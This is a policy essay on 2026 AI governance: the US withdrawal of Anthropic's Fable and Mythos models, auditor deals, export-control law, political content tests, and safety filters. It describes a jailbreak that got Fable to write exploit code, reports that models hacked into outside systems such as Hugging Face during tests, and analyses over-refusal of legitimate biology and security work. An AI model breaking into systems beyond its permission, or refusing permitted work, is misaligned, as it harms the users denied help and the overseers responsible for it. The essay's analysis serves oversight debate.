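Anthropic had a good opportunity to explain the decision in its letter to Parliament on 4 December. White wrote that the company greatly values its work with the institute, but did not mention Mythos 5.1. There could be a good reason for the refusal, such as a lack of time before the release or concerns about sharing a sensitive model. The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the refusal was not permanent.

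Five weeks after news of the refusal, Anthropic announced METR's new access. The two evaluators do different work, and METR got far deeper access than a pre-release test requires, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic was replacing a strict evaluator with a friendly one. But Anthropic made both decisions, and the public has to trust that its reasons were good. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing, for each major release, which evaluators they turned down and why.

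### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in external auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital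 or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

All of this is voluntary. There is a date for hiring the auditors but none for finishing an audit or publishing its results. Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, which favours firms that already work with the company.

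Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that helped design its safety controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the company before they start, work to defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, be accredited.

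Desai also has a conflict of interest, because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited auditors. This is a reason for caution about her preference for accreditation. Requiring it might exclude a group like METR, which knows more about frontier models than most audit firms do. The conflict doesn't affect her point about the missing definitions, which anyone can check by reading the accord.

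Under the accord, a company picks its auditor, agrees a price and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Gujarat's plants did the same under the old rules, except that they had to choose a certified auditor and change firms after three years. A public overseer could eventually set such rules for AI. Until then, the six companies could publish their auditors' contracts, including the fee, any other business between the company and its auditor, and who may end the contract early. They could also hire auditors for a fixed term of several years, so that one who reported bad news in the first year would still have the job in the second.

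## Government power to block or limit a release

A government can keep a model off the market, but an auditor can't, even when its findings are unfavorable. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days without publishing its evidence, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

### From the executive order to the withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government access to these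 models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

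Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

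On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Four days later he withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Fable was back on sale on 1 July.

### Who tested Fable, and what changed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

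The technique in Amazon's report was narrower. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its first account, on 12 June, Anthropic had described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and had not mentioned the exploit code.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, an attacker could already have used other models to get what Amazon's researchers got from Fable. But the comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report, and officials had to worry about what a more determined attacker could have done with the same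 technique. Six weeks after the order, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether any third party had validated them.

The main change before Fable's return was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic trained it with the government's help and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This is partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably fine, so that someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only harmless material. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable's return, users were complaining about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions.

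CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why an emergency order was needed. CAISI's account might explain it, but the administration had reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The public therefore knows the government's verdict only through Anthropic, the company under assessment.

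### The government's security case

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own claims. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who completely defeated them would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

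Officials who received a credible report of a jailbreak could not quickly find out how serious it was. Waiting to act on a serious one might let foreign intelligence services use the model in attacks that nobody could undo, while officials who cut off access could restore it later if the jailbreak proved minor. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk of this kind, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

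The administration also says it tried milder measures. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

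Events in July made the general worry look more reasonable. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. No malicious user was involved in those cases, so the incidents show that the hacking ability was real but not that Fable's safeguards were weak.

The case for such a drastic remedy is much weaker. Officials left other models on the market that could apparently do the same things. In an open letter, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts told the administration that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They also said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so taking the best tools away from defenders was itself dangerous.

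The government may have had better evidence than it showed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. But the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected that the order was further retaliation. Officials who acted in good faith can't easily rebut that suspicion without published evidence.

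### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter departed from earlier practice in several ways.

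| | Earlier practice | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce controlled | Source code, technical information and, briefly, model weights | The AI model itself |
| What counted as an export | Transferring the software or technology | Using the model remotely |
| Whom a military-intelligence control covered | Users linked to particular countries | Every foreign national in the world |

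Remote use matters most, because a customer who prompts Fable never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The weights stay on servers that the customer cannot open. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

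Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule might cover an Anthropic engineer with access to the weights, but it is much less clear that it would cover a customer. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

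The government's best reply is probably that distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the Harvard essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable a release.

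Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible. He suggested that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they gave someone information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would be a good reason to control those particular answers, but Lutnick restricted the models for all uses, including contracts and homework.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the export law. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export.

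The department therefore still has a power that nobody has tested in court. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lets it restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had represented Legion. Those commitments are to find and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic has published a longer list of promises, including early access for government testers and computing power for their research, but the exact terms it agreed with the department remain undisclosed.

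### Voluntary testing that companies can't safely refuse

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that the government had created a licensing system while denying it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while Fable was offline, he called the executive order's voluntary testing a de facto system of prior approval with unknown requirements. He thought even the administration didn't know what it would accept, and he expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

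Ball thought the security concerns were real and had raised similar ones inside the White House. He agreed with the administration that something had to be done but objected to its approach. Companies recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so a delay of several weeks can be very expensive. Developers also improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while it is unavailable. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which stood to lose from such delays, though he wrote that the views were his own.

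His prediction was too pessimistic. Fable returned at the start of July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely later that month, before the government had finished its testing framework. But the releases support his complaint about unknown requirements, because officials approved both without publishing a standard that the next company could follow.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that the programme is less voluntary than it looks. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process. The executive order says only that its own section on testing doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so his answer doesn't contradict it. Lutnick relied on export law rather than on that section.

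In one respect, companies are worse off than under an ordinary licensing system, because a licence normally gives its holder some assurance that it may sell its product. Anthropic submitted Fable for government testing and reportedly got approval, but still had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

Anthropic wants Congress to create a power to block releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In an essay that month, he wrote that the government should be able to block models that such testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. He took this position before the letter arrived, so it was not just a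 convenient response to it.

Agreeing to be bound by technical facts is easier than agreeing on what those facts show. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. With these criteria, a government tester would at least know what to measure. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same.

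If officials use this scale to compare each jailbreak only with what other models can already do, a dangerous ability becomes acceptable once enough companies have released models that have it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its other Glasswing partners. These companies know the subject well, but they have a commercial interest in how strict the scale is. A government that used it to block models would be holding smaller companies to rules that their largest competitors helped write.

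### Who gets a restricted model

A restricted release is usually a compromise between selling a model to everyone and not releasing it at all. It also gives whoever chooses the users a good deal of power.

Anthropic first decided who could use its Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. After 26 June, Lutnick decided who could use Mythos 5. He approved more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An approved company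 would have to consider that it might lose access if it publicly criticised the Commerce Department, even if no official ever threatened this.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without a legal order. Two White House offices asked the company to begin with a small group of partners, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before an American model's launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies, which its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The public wording suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and informed officials, but under the process Altman described, officials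 could reject a customer.

OpenAI objected to making the limits permanent, because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users. It accepted them as the quickest route to a general release. Two weeks earlier, the government had shut down the newest models of OpenAI's main competitor, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

The security argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. With early access, a bank or a maker of widely used software can find and fix its own vulnerabilities before attackers have the same model. This can also protect people without access, because a repaired browser or operating system is safer for everyone who installs the update. For this reason, Anthropic released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April to companies that maintain critical infrastructure.

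The head start's value depends on who gets it and how long it lasts. Trump's executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get defensive tools, but a list of 20 companies can include few of them. If competing models are only months behind, defenders have only months to find and fix their vulnerabilities. The complete shutdown between 12 and 26 June gave defenders no head start, because it took Mythos 5 away from them too.

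Approved companies also get commercial advantages. A security firm that can use Mythos 5 can offer its customers a better service than a rival that can't, even if the rival is just as trustworthy. A government that chooses a model's users will often be choosing among companies with mixed interests. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells its own models, reported the jailbreak and offered one of the routes to GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that it reported the jailbreak to gain an advantage, and as an investor it had something to lose.

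Users abroad had the least influence. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated to discover how much they depended on decisions in Washington. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Several European politicians called for the continent to build its own AI systems. If they succeed, the US government will have less control over frontier AI.

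Independent testers lost access along with everyone else, which made the companies' claims harder to verify. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Academic researchers without approved access couldn't test this claim during the preview. Lutnick's order would also have applied to foreign evaluators such as the UK's AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. If a government restricts a model because it doubts the safeguards, it has good reason to exempt the people who test them.

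Ball's broader worry was that the few users given access would mostly be already powerful organisations, including the government. The limits on GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 were too brief to test this. A permanent system of approved users would be more worrying, particularly if the public couldn't see how officials chose the users.

### Safeguards for a blocking order

A government can keep the power to stop a dangerous release and still avoid most of what went wrong in June. At a minimum, developers need to know in advance what could get a model blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration completed its testing framework in August and reviewed it with the leading developers, but declined to publish it. The benchmark that determines which models need review is classified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges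 that some of this secrecy may be unavoidable, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems.

Officials can publish a threshold without publishing the test. De Mooy points out that export rules on encryption have long stated the key lengths they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and use a threshold for training computation as a first screen. Computation alone is a poor guide, because later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. Officials could also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* recommends. A small hospital, for example, could then find out whether it qualifies.

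Developers also need to see the evidence against them. On 12 June Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, which is a poor basis for fixing a technical fault. Six days later, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to provide the evaluations behind his decision and to say whether other models had the same ability. The department could give the developer the full findings in confidence and publish a summary without the method of attack. The summary should at least include who tested the model and whether they compared it with others. An evaluator with no stake in the outcome should also reproduce the finding, so that a report from one company isn't enough to take another company's product off the market.

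Notice gives a company a chance to fix the problem before it has to shut anything down. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, though officials say they had spent hours that day asking for its cooperation. One objection is that a warning gives attackers time to use the flaw. A confidential warning wouldn't alert attackers, but they might find the flaw anyway, so a government needs an immediate measure milder than a shutdown. Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger, from a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. In June, for example, Anthropic might have sent all security-related requests to an older model while it worked on the new classifier, so that other users could keep using Fable.

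Time limits matter because officials have little reason to hurry once a model is offline. They may be blamed for an attack if they lift an order too early, whereas the company and its customers bear most of the harm from a delay. The members of Congress had to ask Lutnick what his timetable was. Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. If officials missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Three days is too short to assess a frontier model from scratch, but he argues that reviewers would only have to check one reported flaw against tests they had already done.

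That would take more staff than CAISI has. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 people and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. With so few staff, a dangerous model could go back on sale when an automatic deadline passes because nobody had time to finish testing it. A government that accepts deadlines therefore has to pay for enough reviewers to meet them.

Finally, somebody outside the department has to be able to overturn its decision. The letter of 30 June does not guarantee Anthropic a hearing or an appeal if the department decides that the company has broken its commitments. An appeal would have to be quick to be useful, and judges might have to examine classified evidence in private. Customers also need a way to challenge an order, because a developer that wants the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate. US courts can sometimes rule on a dispute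 that has already ended if it is likely to happen again and too brief to litigate in time. But somebody has to keep the case going, and Legion had little to gain from doing so after Fable came back.

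## When safety standards restrict lawful speech and use

A government can turn a safety test into a control on content by listing forbidden outputs, setting a pass rate, and making a model's release or sale depend on the result. This method works for any list, whether it includes explanations of nerve gas or criticism of a president.

### China's pre-release test

China has the most complete system of this kind. Since August 2023 its rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches publicly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) reports that 238 services registered in 2024.

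The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), describes how to test a model and lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, including inciting subversion of state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Terrorism, violence and pornography are in the same group. The other risks are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of poor answer in sensitive services such as medicine.

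Companies write their own question banks, update them at least monthly, and test the model on a random sample.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

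Companies also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard's English translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

A model that refused to discuss politics at all would exceed the limit on unnecessary refusals, because the questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Its answers also must not harm the national image, so the easiest way to meet both requirements is probably to repeat the official account.

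The 90% pass rate also combines very different failures. A model that sometimes helps terrorists can get the same score as one that sometimes criticises the Communist Party, so outsiders can infer little about how dangerous a model is from the score alone.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models, released between 2023 and 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of them, and DeepSeek's model refused about 36%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

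Censored training data might explain part of the gap, since Chinese models learn from an internet that the government has already censored. But the choice of Chinese or English made less difference than the choice of a Chinese or foreign model, and the gap shrank on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, also predated the 2023 rules, though it is only one model. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

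A newer experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of politics on refusals. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models lawful, peaceful political requests and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in invented cities. They refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government (54% compared with 24%). Similarly, Chinese social media censors have long suppressed collective action more heavily than criticism.

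US models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Liu and colleagues can't say why. Training data may be one reason. Fortune (2026) reported on research suggesting that China's controlled media affects American models too, though the research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. The models may also have refused because organising a petition can be dangerous in China.

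Counting only refusals understates the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused less often but deflected more, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their responses in Chinese and 2% in English. The restrictions were also easy to evade. In a separate, preliminary test, an automated search for new wordings got answers to about three-quarters of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. The restrictions therefore mainly affect ordinary users, who won't try dozens of wordings.

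### Political tests in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", according to CDO Magazine. Under guidance issued in December, developers must not deliberately build political judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, as GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains. Suppliers can use documents such as training summaries and evaluation scores to show that they comply, and agencies may not ask for a model's weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, Government Executive (2025) reported. They can end a contract if a model doesn't comply, according to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying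 AI*, a guide by the supplier Fiddler AI.

The order is much milder than China's system. A company that fails can still sell its model to customers outside the federal government, and the guidance sets no list of forbidden answers or national pass rate. But suppliers are less sure what would fail. A company that wants federal contracts might make its model more cautious for all its customers, because separate versions cost money.

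The order's idea of neutrality is also political. MeriTalk reports that the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion principles as suppressing or distorting facts. A later administration could keep the same test and use it against a different set of ideas.

CAISI applied a more direct political test in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. In the same list of findings, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese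 Communist Party narratives as the US models.

CAISI's report was closer to a product review than to a ruling by China's regulator, because it didn't decide whether anyone could release or buy a model. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the political distortion is real, and a newspaper choosing a model would want to know about it. The problem is that a government security agency was judging political statements, and only those that favoured a rival government. The score would be more credible if CAISI also counted false claims that favour Washington, or if researchers outside government did the scoring.

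NIST reports that CAISI later gave the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score". The five domains NIST lists for CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 include cybersecurity and mathematics, but none is political. Separating political tests from security tests makes the security results easier to trust.

### Why filters block so many harmless requests

Safety filters can restrict lawful use even when nobody has a political aim. Over-refusal (blocking harmless requests) is hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare.

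Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes. In general, the share of blocks that are correct is *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

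A laboratory test can easily hide this. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

The filter may still be worth having. It blocks about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one, which is justified if the harmful request could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it is an insult.

### Biologists and security researchers

Over-refusal affects biologists and security researchers most, because their ordinary work resembles the misuse that filters are designed to block. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 frontier models on 141 biology research prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that framed the task the same way but differed in risk, with one benign, one borderline and one dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Across models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

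Weidener and Brkić also measured how well each model distinguished levels of risk, using Youden's *J*, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than earlier versions', and the model was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that its extra refusals mostly blocked safer work. A weakness of the measure is that a real biologist may have a good reason to ask a dual-use question.

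Security researchers have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, and the safety-focused model refused 19.5%, about three times as many as the open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The paper suggests that models react to keywords. Keywords can't be the whole explanation, because the figures imply that only about 5% of the requests contained them and that most refusals were of requests without them.

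Over-refusal could make everyone less safe. A defender whose model refuses to help may lose time during an attack or switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, which the attacker can also use.

### Verifying users

One remedy is to check who users are and why they need access, then relax the filters for those who qualify, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing.

The relaxed filter is essential because verified users may gain little if they get the same filter as everyone else. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models still reacted to attack-related words when users said they had permission. The original filter would also block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one if vetting makes harmful requests ten times rarer than in the earlier example. The remaining risk is that someone who steals a verified account gets a more useful tool than an ordinary account would provide.

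Verification can't help people who don't qualify. A student or freelance researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a foreign hospital may depend on another government's approval. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that controlled access can lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Verification also lets a company see which sensitive subjects a named person is studying.

There is little public evidence of how much these programs reduce over-refusal. Developers could provide some by publishing how many people apply, how many they reject, how long approval takes, and how often the model refuses the same requests before and after verification.

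### When a government can force disclosure

The First Amendment restricts the US government, so a company is generally free to decide what its model refuses. If the government requires the company to explain those decisions, the requirement must pass one of several legal tests. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and narrowly tailored means. Courts usually apply an easier test, *Central Hudson*, to commercial speech, which is roughly what a business says to sell its products. The easiest test, *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

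In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that required large social media platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California defended the law as a transparency measure. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting requirement probably unconstitutional. It held that a platform's view on whether a post about election fraud is misinformation is protected political speech, even if the view appears in a company policy. It did not decide whether California could require platforms to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them without mentioning particular categories.

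A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement for platforms to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted by AEI, that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". A rule that requires only a risk assessment can therefore be unconstitutional if the risk comes from lawful speech.

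California's law on AI training data has done better so far. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. In his order, reproduced by Reason (2026), he treated the summary as commercial speech and found no plan to censor models based on their data. But LawAI notes that he cautioned that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

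*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. California argues that the training-data summaries help people choose a product. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports the law because the public knows little about how companies build AI systems.

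Disclosures about AI safety probably fall between the two cases. A test score or a count of incidents is close to factual information about a product. A company's judgement that its risk is "low" is more like an opinion. People inside Anthropic, for example, disagreed over its misalignment rating. A state law requiring companies to disclose methods and results would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring their opinions. A requirement to report how a model handles political subjects would be the hardest to defend.

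### Whether a model's answers are speech

Blocking a model raises a harder free-speech question than requiring a report. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as quoted in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case later settled, so the court never finally decided whether the output was speech.

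FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that without protection, officials would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI may provide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of officials ordering chatbots to recognise only two genders. The Cato Institute (2026) argues for protection by comparing developers' choices to those of parade organisers and social media platforms, which the Supreme Court has protected even though organisers and platforms combine many people's voices.

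The argument against protecting a model's output as speech is that no person chooses, or even sees, most of it. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in 2024 about platforms that leave moderation decisions to AI. A model's output can also have direct effects, as when an agent sends commands that break into a computer, and it would make little sense to treat those commands as an opinion.

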